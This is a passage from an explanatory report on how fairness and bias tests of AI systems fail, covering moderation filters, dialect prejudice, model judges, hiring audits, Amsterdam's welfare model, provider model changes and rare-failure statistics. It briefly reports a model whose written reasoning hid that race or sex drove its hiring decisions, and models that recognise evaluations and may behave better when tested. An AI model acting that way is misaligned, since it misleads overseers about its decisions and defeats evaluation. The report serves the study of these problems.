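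The decision cut-off explains part of this. Hartmann and colleagues also measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perspective's AUC on the same set was 83 per cent, while its accuracy was 62 per cent. It often scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones, but most of the hateful texts still fell below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms, and it would not correct the ranking when a friendly message scores higher than a threat.

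Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that false alarms and missed threats both happen because systems judge the form of a message and not what it does. They illustrate this with pairs from HateCheck, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you" both contain the word "queer", but only the second is an attack. The four systems that Röttger and colleagues tested correctly classified only about 18 to 40 per cent of the harmless texts with reclaimed slurs. They handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few reclaimed slurs.

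Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open systems in eleven languages. Two of the systems were current guard models, language models trained to filter harmful messages. For each language, they compared a system's AUC with how accurately an individual native speaker judged the same texts. The system did reliably worse than the native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the systems' best and worst languages grew.

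A fairness test should not measure false positives alone, because a filter that cannot process a language and flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. Speakers of that language would appear to get the fairest treatment, even though the filter let through every threat against them. Raising a cut-off to reduce false positives for speakers of a dialect can also leave them less protected from abuse.

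The proposed remedy is to detect acts, such as asking a child to keep a secret or demanding money, because these occur in every language. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, have not tested whether such a system would do better. They know of no public test set for grooming, coercion or scams that pairs harmful messages with harmless ones that use the same words.

### When the answer key is the problem

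A benchmark with fixed answers avoids the need to interpret free text, but its validity depends on the answer key. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 inventory of pitfalls in stereotype benchmarks, by Blodgett and colleagues, for the problem that these benchmarks often define and measure stereotypes poorly.

In a common type of test item, a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", and software compares the jobs. If the model writes "nurse" more often for the woman, it may be repeating a stereotype or reflecting who works as a nurse. The item does not specify whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be, so a difference between the two lists has no clear meaning. More than half of the 37 fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed had this flaw.

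They also found that 32 of the 37 treated any difference between groups as an error. A model could get a perfect score by ignoring group membership, which is sometimes wrong. In one of their own test items, a clothing store forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The model must choose which item the store might refuse to let an interviewee wear: a baseball cap, a hijab, or neither, because neither needs special treatment. The right answer is the baseball cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religious practice.

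Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases "difference awareness". They wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the groups call for different answers, and in the other half they do not. Two scores follow:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{\text{correct group chosen}}{\text{all questions where groups differ}}$$

$$\text{CtxtAware} = \frac{\text{correct group chosen}}{\text{correct group chosen} + \text{any group chosen where groups do not differ}}$$

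Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions where the groups differ and 1,000 where they don't. It picks the right group in 600 of the first set and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the second. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that always answered "no difference" would have a difference awareness of zero, but it would get every question in the second set right, and that set resembles an ordinary fairness benchmark.

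The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o looked the fairest on two established benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1. On the new measures, they rarely scored above 0.75, where guessing would give 0.33. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

Instructions to be unbiased made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences improved it, but the models then also reported differences where there were none.

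Half of these benchmarks have factual answers, and the other half depend on values, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit from an underrepresented group. Someone who rejects the value will also reject the answer key. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose and not to average across them. This is more candid than using an answer key with hidden values, but it means two teams can test the same model and reach different verdicts.

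*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) disputes what the scores measure. It argues that models may well recognise the relevant differences, but fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone the same when they have to find a difference and decide what follows from it in one step. Its method has the model identify the differences first and then decide, which did significantly better than asking for the answer in one step across four benchmarks and ten models. If that explanation is right, a low score partly reflects how the tester posed the question, and "awareness" is a misleading name for what the score measures.

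### Prejudice that direct questions miss

A benchmark can also fail because its questions about prejudice are too direct. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for prejudice without mentioning race. They adapted the "matched guise" experiments of the 1960s, in which listeners heard recordings in two languages or dialects and judged the speakers' characters.

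*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the preprint of the study, describes how researchers gave a language model a text in African American English or in standard American English and had it predict what the writer was like. In one version the two texts differed only in dialect, while in the other they also differed in meaning, as they do in real life. The researchers then applied the method to decisions about jobs and criminal justice.

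The models associated the dialect with more negative traits, but when the researchers named African Americans directly, the same models gave comparatively positive descriptions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was greatest in the newer models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Training had improved the answers to direct questions, but the judgements of dialect speakers stayed harsh, and a benchmark made only of direct questions would have missed them.

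However, *Aligning to What?* (2025) reports that every model it tested was unfavourable to African Americans even when the prompt named them.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a version in standard English that crowd workers had written to express the same intent. The models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and aggression. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's $d$:

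$$d = \frac{\text{average difference in rating within a pair}}{\text{standard deviation of those differences}}$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they rated the standard English version more favourably on nearly every trait. The gap was smallest for determination, at under 0.2, and reached 0.59 to 0.69 for how articulate the tweet was. When the models saw both versions together, most gaps widened, and DeepSeek-V3's values of $d$ rose by 52 per cent on average.

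The choice of traits and the translations may explain some of the dialect's lower ratings. Anyone who takes "articulate" to mean "close to standard English" will rate the dialect lower by definition, and the crowd workers may have softened the tone of some tweets as they rewrote them. These explanations account less well for the lower ratings for intelligence. Whatever the cause, an employer who used the ratings would penalize applicants who write in the dialect.

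Retraining only partly helped. The researchers trained Llama to give the dialect tweets the ratings it had given their standard versions. When the model rated one tweet at a time, the gap shrank for half of the traits and grew for others, including intelligence. The results for side-by-side ratings were just as mixed.

The study shows that the prejudice persisted in models newer than those Hofmann and colleagues tested. All three models date from 2024, so it does not show whether the leading models of 2025 and 2026 have the same prejudice.

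### What model judges add

To use a model judge, a tester writes a rubric, such as "mark the reply as harmful if it demeans a group", and gives it to the judge with the reply. The judge returns a grade or picks the better of two replies, and the software counts the grades as it would count a classifier's labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to such judges.

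Kondapally and colleagues found the larger dialect gaps in side-by-side grading, so that format is risky for text by people who write in different dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites similar evidence about reward models, which score a language model's replies during its training. These models often scored standard English higher, and were 4 per cent less accurate on average with text in African American English. A judge that did the same would reward a chatbot for steering users away from their own dialect.

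A tester also can't assume that more context will help a model as it helped people. Sap and colleagues' raters became more lenient when they learned a tweet's dialect. Naming the dialect widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model in the side-by-side ratings, but narrowed it for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when the models rated tweets one at a time. A tester would have to check the effect for each model and each rating format.

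Language models used as evaluators also have difficulty with harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions, which are small everyday slights. De Wynter and colleagues (2025), cited by Sabadin and colleagues, found this when they used such models in 28 languages.

Unlike word lists, model judges can use context that a tester supplies, such as the sender's age, the sender's relationship to the recipient and earlier messages. A stranger who sends "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a 13-year-old may be grooming the child, while an older sibling who sends it may be planning a surprise present. Sabadin and colleagues use this example to show that no scorer can separate the two cases from the words alone.

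General ability also seems to help. *AfriGuard* (2026), which tests safety in African languages, found that general-purpose language models classified unsafe requests better than specialised guard models did. It also found that a model's safety is hard to separate from its command of a language. A model that misunderstands a harmful request may give a useless answer, which a scorer could mistake for a refusal, so testers may overestimate how well the model refuses such requests.

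Human raters are a weak standard in their own way. Hartmann and colleagues note that moderators, some of whom earn as little as $1.80 an hour, suffer severe mental health problems from reading distressing material. Raters also disagree. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, pairs of raters gave the same answer about whether a tweet could offend anyone 76 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement was luck, which a statistic called kappa removes:

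$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.48, which implies chance agreement of about 54 per cent. The raters therefore achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa was only 0.30 on whether a tweet offended them personally.

A judge that disagrees with one rater is therefore not necessarily wrong, and a high overall agreement rate can hide frequent disagreement with a smaller group of raters. Suppose three-quarters of the raters are white, as in that experiment. A judge that agreed with white raters every time and with everyone else only half the time would still have an overall agreement rate of 87.5 per cent. A tester who wants to know whether the judge recognises racism needs to calculate the rate separately for each group of raters.

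### Whose idea of fairness

Changing the raters may not be enough if the test rests on one culture's assumptions. Barcomb and colleagues argue that most fairness tests measure how well a system fits Western ideals, but their results are treated as universal. The tests use Western demographic categories, for example, and often take the majority group's performance as the standard, so any difference in another group's performance counts as a deficiency.

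Barcomb and colleagues also describe conflicts that no threshold would settle. A test may require full transparency from a system that contains knowledge a community considers its own and does not want disclosed. Some communities may not want the system at all, perhaps because of the energy it uses, and a better fairness score would not address that objection. The researchers propose data sets made for particular countries and cultures, tests that accept several conflicting answers, and a role for affected communities in defining fairness as well as labelling data.

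The paper is a position paper with no measurements, and it notes that it was written from universities in the Global North. Other studies support parts of its argument. Four of Wang and colleagues' eight benchmarks explicitly depend on the United States, and Sabadin and colleagues found the large differences between languages described above.

Common tests are still necessary alongside local ones. In a 2023 report cited by Sabadin and colleagues, Amnesty International said that Meta's moderation failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. People in that position would benefit from a comparison that can show when they get less protection than English speakers. Such a comparison can measure missed threats the same way in every language, while native speakers decide what counts as a threat in their own.

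Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people hold different and sometimes incompatible ideas of what it is. In their view, many disputes about fairness measures are disputes about values, and people should argue about them as such. Once a value is built into a formula, the people affected by the formula find that value harder to challenge.

### Keeping disagreement in the score

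The usual way to handle disagreement between raters is to take a majority vote and discard the minority's ratings. With few raters, the result depends partly on chance. If 60 per cent of all possible raters would call a post offensive, a randomly chosen panel of five will vote that it is not offensive 32 per cent of the time.

More raters reduce the luck but not the effect of who they are. Suppose 100 people rate a joke in African American English. Of 75 raters who do not speak the dialect, 48 find it offensive (64 per cent), and of 25 who do, 4 find it offensive (16 per cent). The total is 52 out of 100, so the majority label is "offensive". If both groups had equal weight, the figure would be 40 per cent and the label would change. In general, the score is

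$$s = \sum_g w_g s_g$$

where $s_g$ is the share of group $g$ that finds the text offensive and $w_g$ is the group's weight. A majority vote sets each weight by how many people from the group happened to sign up for the work.

To keep the disagreement, the data set has to store every rater's answer, along with any background information the rater is willing to give. A developer can then train a classifier to predict the share of each group that would object, instead of a single label. A tester can also grade a model judge against these shares. A judge that labels the joke offensive with complete confidence matches the majority label, but its confidence exceeds the share of raters who found the joke offensive by 36 percentage points among people who do not speak the dialect and by 84 among those who do.

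The release pipeline still needs a verdict, so someone has to decide how much weight each group's ratings get. Dialect speakers' ratings could count most for a joke between them, and a group's ratings could count most for a message aimed at that group. The team could also have a person review any text on which the groups differ by more than a set amount. This costs more, and small groups are still a problem because five ratings per text are too few to divide by group. Testers can compare groups more reliably across hundreds of texts than on any single text.

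Some disagreement between raters comes from prejudice, but a team can keep prejudiced answers in the data without counting them toward the final label. Sabadin and colleagues report a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A team that has only the majority labels can't tell how much those raters influenced them. If the dataset also includes each rater's answers, the team can recalculate the labels without those raters and see which ones change.

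## Why results from the test setting may not hold in use

Even a score that keeps every rater's opinion describes only how a system behaved under test conditions. After release, users write longer prompts, and the people a system assesses may differ from those in the test data. The company that supplies the model may also change it without telling anyone.

### Short tests and realistic tasks

Many bias benchmarks use prompts far shorter than users would normally write. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) call these "trick tests" in *Bias in Language Models*, and they tested whether the results predict bias in more realistic tasks. Their trick test gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared how likely the next word was to be male ("he", "his") or female ("she", "her"). The test covered 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women.

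For the same occupations, they then had the models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, profiles of imaginary product users, and short paragraphs for people learning English. The researchers generated at least 30 texts per occupation for each task and used the pronouns to classify each as being about a man or a woman.

Three scores summarise the results, for the trick test as well as the longer tasks:

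$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o |p_o^m - p_o^f| \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p_o^m - p_o^f) \qquad \text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p_o^s - p_o^a)$$

Here $O$ is the number of occupations, and $p_o^m$ and $p_o^f$ are the male and female shares for occupation $o$. The share that matches the stereotype is $p_o^s$, and the share that goes against it is $p_o^a$. If a model makes 80 per cent of nurses women and 80 per cent of mechanics men, its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.6, but its skew is zero because the two gaps cancel out.

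If the trick test were a good guide to performance on the realistic tasks, it would rank the models in roughly the same order as those tasks do. A rank correlation measures how closely the two orders match. It is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Correlation with the trick test | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
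| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation between results on the trick test and the realistic tasks is 0.12. A team that used the trick test to pick the least biased of the seven models would have picked the wrong one in all nine cases, while a random choice would be right about one time in seven. The realistic tasks did not predict each other either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write lopsided user profiles.

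With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship between the trick test and realistic bias. The models were several generations old by 2026, and nobody measured whether the stories affected any children. Still, the study shows that developers had little basis for treating these benchmarks as a proxy for bias in use. Lum and colleagues note that Google and Anthropic had presented better scores on another short benchmark, BBQ, as evidence of reduced bias.

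### What a company description did to hiring decisions

The effect of extra detail is easier to see when the system makes a decision. Earlier researchers had given language models pairs of CVs that differed only in the candidate's name, and found that an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the racial and gender gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated such tests with prompts closer to those an employer might use. They added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

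Every prompt still contained an instruction against bias. With the simple prompts, the four open models tested showed gaps in interview rates of less than about 2 per cent. When the prompts included details about Meta, one of these models, Mistral Small, favoured Black candidates over white ones by 11 per cent. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 per cent when they had to answer only "yes" or "no".

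The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning first, but it came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so the researchers replaced it with an older version for that test. A team that tested one combination of answer format and hiring instruction would therefore have learned little about other combinations.

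The largest gaps were about 12 per cent, and they consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was the cause, but gaps of a similar size remained after it was removed. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the signal of race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either, so a reviewer who read it would have seen no sign of bias.

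These prompts were still less realistic than actual recruitment, because they generally had no detailed job description and the real CVs all came from information technology. An employer can avoid part of the problem by testing the exact prompt it plans to use, with its own job descriptions and answer format, and repeating the test whenever someone edits the prompt.

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model itself. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called vectors. The researchers averaged these vectors for text about Black people and for text about white people, and used the difference to find a direction $u$ associated with race. They did the same for sex. During use, the edit replaces each vector $v$ with

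$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. The edit moves every candidate to the same midpoint and leaves the rest of the vector alone. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 per cent in every setting tested, including one in which the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which an employer that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

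Researchers also tend to evaluate fairness-testing tools under unusually simple conditions. Some of these tools, called test generators, automatically alter inputs to find two people who differ only in a characteristic such as race but receive different decisions. *Contexts Matter* (Du and Chen, 2024) reviewed 53 papers on fairness testing and found that 41 assumed fixed conditions for all three factors it studied: how well developers had tuned the model's settings, whether the training sample was balanced, and whether its labels were biased.

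They then varied these conditions across 10,800 cases, combining 12 data sets, three test generators, ten settings for each factor and ten combinations of measures. The generators generally did worse when the model was poorly tuned and better when the data were biased, and their ranking could also change. A team choosing a generator from published results may therefore pick the wrong one for its own model. If the generator finds few unfair decisions, the model may be fair, or the model's settings may have made unfair decisions harder to find.

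### Amsterdam's welfare model

Even when test prompts are realistic, they may not represent the people the system will be used on. Amsterdam tested a welfare model on real applications and corrected the bias it found, but then saw a different bias in live use.

Amsterdam began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers chose which welfare applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted software to make the first selection so investigators would bother fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article based on a joint investigation by three news organisations.

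Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use sex, nationality or age. Lighthouse Reports, one of the organisations in the investigation, obtained the model and designed tests that the city ran on its own confidential data. For the original model, the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were:

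| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second row as its fairness measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The last row shows the opposite disparity between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

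These results came from a trial on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before automating a decision. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data, making some past cases count more than others. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. This made the model less likely to associate a non-Western background with errors. The city's tests then showed almost equal shares of wrongly flagged people for the two nationality groups, but the gap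 between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

The city had reason to be optimistic. According to *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost every sensitive characteristic and selected cases better than staff did. An employee would check each flag before a full investigation, and another would make the final decision. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte were among those who approved the project.

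### What the clients' council objected to

In autumn 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the developers to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for the project to end because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was "disproportionate".

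The council wrote this before the city ran its first bias test in May 2022, and no result of that test could have resolved its objection. Equal error rates would have shown that the city spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, but the council doubted that the city should run such an experiment on applicants at all. The project manager, Paul de Koning, told the reporters that he doubted the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. In an earlier scandal over child care benefits, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

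### What the live pilot found

In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. Lighthouse found that the model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both differences were the reverse of those in the original model. The number of investigations rose, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed.

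The mix of cases explains part of the failure. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. The same error rates produce a larger share of wrong flags when fewer cases merit investigation. If a model flags 70 per cent of the applications that merit investigation and 30 per cent of the rest, 70 per cent of its flags are right when half of all applications merit investigation. When only 7 per cent do, about 15 per cent of its flags are right.

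Lighthouse concluded that the city had set the decision cut-off too low and could have reduced the number of flags by raising it. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. Differences in how staff judged the flagged cases may have contributed, since the model's new errors resembled those of the caseworkers and the city had acknowledged that deciding what merited investigation was subjective. Chance may also have played a part, because a short pilot leaves small numbers in each group.

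Accounts of why the city stopped also differ. Lighthouse reports that the city shelved the project in November 2023 after finding that the bias had returned in the opposite direction. A project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, a research-sharing website, describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen measures and attributes the decision to the city council, whose members shared many of the Participation Council's concerns. Political opposition may well have mattered, but Lighthouse's figures make it hard to call the pilot a success. Those figures also have weaknesses, since the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran the analysis.

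Amsterdam tested far more than most. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Even so, without a live pilot, Amsterdam might have launched Smart Check permanently based on its earlier tests.

### When the provider changes the model

Amsterdam controlled its own model, but many organisations rent a language model from a provider and send it requests over the internet using the model's name. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, which makes sense only if the model behind the tool stays largely the same.

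Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested this by repeating one audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total. Each request gave a model a start-up's pitch and asked whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their university and their name, which signalled sex and origin. Half had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half had attended less prestigious universities in the same countries.

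By the second audit, only one of the original four models, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way under the same name. The prompts were identical in both audits, but the model gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more a year later. That advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. An advantage of 0.30 standard deviations for French names over white American ones disappeared.

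Whether these changes are statistically significant depends on what counts as a separate piece of evidence. If each of the 5,400 answers per audit counts separately, both changes are significant. But the answers involved only 36 founder names, and an auditor wants to know whether the result would hold for other names. When Facchini analysed the results by name and corrected for testing nine effects, no single change was significant. Taken together, the nine effects did differ between the two years (p = 0.005). So there is good evidence that the overall pattern shifted, but much weaker evidence about which bias changed.

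When the test was repeated after five weeks, GPT-4.1's advantage for elite universities had only moved from 0.37 to 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation for the one-year change. The advantage in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, even though the model's name stayed the same, and this change survived the stricter test by name. One repeat is not enough to show whether the change is lasting or temporary.

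Replacing a model can also move the bias to a different part of the decision. An older DeepSeek model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, among those it funded, gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more but funded them 33 points more often. An auditor who checked only the amounts, based on the older model's results, would have missed most of the newer model's bias.

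The direction of a bias can change too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares 14 language models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, each on 24,024 pairs of job applications with distinctively Black or white names. Racial bias reversed direction between earlier and later generations. An employer that had adjusted its process to offset an older model's bias could add to the newer model's bias by keeping the adjustment after an upgrade.

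Facchini's audit has limits. Education is not a legally protected characteristic, and an investor might defend a preference for elite universities. The software did not record which model answered in 2025, so the 2025 part of the audit depends on the surviving code. Facchini also formed the main hypotheses about change after seeing the first two rounds of data. But some of the evidence about expiry does not depend on the statistics, because three of the four audited models were no longer available as before.

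Providers give customers little warning of such changes. Their stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months' notice for the models in the study but gave three. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in its online change log. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

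Facchini therefore recommends auditing again after each change to the model, rather than on a fixed date, and recording the exact model version with every answer. Auditing several models also helps. Founders from elite universities had an advantage in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers, so an auditor could reasonably expect the same bias in the next model but could not predict its size. Because providers can change a model without announcing it, a customer also needs to repeat a fixed set of test prompts regularly and compare the answers with earlier ones.

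### Testing in use

Some models can also recognise a test. If they behave better when they suspect one, the score will overstate how well they behave in use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Field testing reduces many of these differences by observing a system with the people and tasks it is meant for. The US standards agency, NIST, made it part of its ARIA programme, which also includes tests of the model alone and testers' attempts to make an application misbehave. In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testers to test whole applications, not just the models behind them.

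A team can begin with a shadow test, in which the system scores new cases but staff decide as before, without seeing the scores. Experts then check a sample of cases, including some the system did not flag, so that they can count what it missed. The test reveals a change in the population without exposing anyone to the system's mistakes, but a live pilot is needed to show how staff will respond to the scores.

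A live pilot also needs a comparison group. Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' selection during its pilot, so the city could not tell how caseworkers would have handled the same applications. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared the two methods on similar people in the same months. It could also have set limits in advance, such as the number of extra investigations that would end the pilot early.

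The main cost of a live pilot falls on the people in it. Suppose a model wrongly flags 14 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women, a relative gap close to the one in Amsterdam. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs about this many people in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.14 \times 0.86 + 0.17 \times 0.83\,]}{(0.17 - 0.14)^2} \approx 2{,}280$$

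Across both groups, the model would wrongly flag about 700 people before the tester could be reasonably sure of finding the bias. A shadow test would only record these flags, but in a live pilot, investigators could ask those people for bank statements or turn up at their homes, and some would wait longer for money they needed.

This is a reason to run the shadow test first and to give a live pilot extra safeguards, such as a second check before any investigation and quick payment while a check is under way. Even a large pilot will miss events too rare to occur while it runs. But a team that skips the pilot will make the same mistakes after launch, when it may no longer be checking for them.

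## How rare situations escape a test suite

Rare situations, also called edge cases, are combinations of circumstances too infrequent to appear reliably in a pilot or in any test set a team could practically build. A system can therefore pass every test and still fail in these situations. A short calculation gives the highest plausible rate of such failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share $p$ of its uses, and a team runs $n$ tests drawn at random from those uses. Each test passes with probability $1-p$, so all of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this probability to 5 per cent:

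$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if $n$ independent tests show no failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. A system that fails that often would still pass all 3,000 tests about one time in 20, and at a million uses a day it would fail 1,000 times a day. To show that it fails less than once a day at that level of use, the team would need 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

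The bound is much weaker for a small group. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the tests has 60 cases, and a failure rate of about 5 per cent is still plausible even if all 60 pass. If the group also accounts for 2 per cent of real use, that rate would mean 1,000 failures in its 20,000 uses a day. So all the daily failures that the full suite cannot rule out might fall on this one group.

Drug researchers have the same problem when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use the rule to set an upper limit on the risk for all patients and for subgroups by age or sex. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same check matters for software. If a scorer recognises only half of all failures, the failure rate could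 plausibly be as high as 0.2 per cent after 3,000 clean results, twice the usual bound.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule applies only when the tests are independent and resemble real use. Many test suites meet neither condition. A team might write 30 questions and have software reword each one 100 times, making 3,000 tests. If the system treats every wording of a question alike, the suite contains only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10 per cent.

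Situations missing from the test suite altogether are a worse problem. If 1 per cent of users, or 10,000 a day, send a photograph of a document but every test uses typed text, the system could fail on every photograph and still pass every test. Adding another million typed tests would not reveal the failure.

The tests also have to be new to the system. If a team repairs the system and reruns the same 3,000 tests until they all pass, the team learns that the repairs worked on those tests, but it can't use the rule to estimate how often the system will fail on others.

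### A million years of testing

Engineers who write software for aircraft met this limit long before AI developers did. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures. They calculated how long a tester would wait to see one:

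| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would also be too few for a good estimate, so a real test would take longer still.

Another way to predict how reliable the final version will be is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate from the trend, but this would take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. The trend line implies that each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter, so 23 repairs would reach the aircraft standard. But a bug that causes failures a quarter as often takes four times as long to find. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, and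 finding the last bug in each of the other programs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

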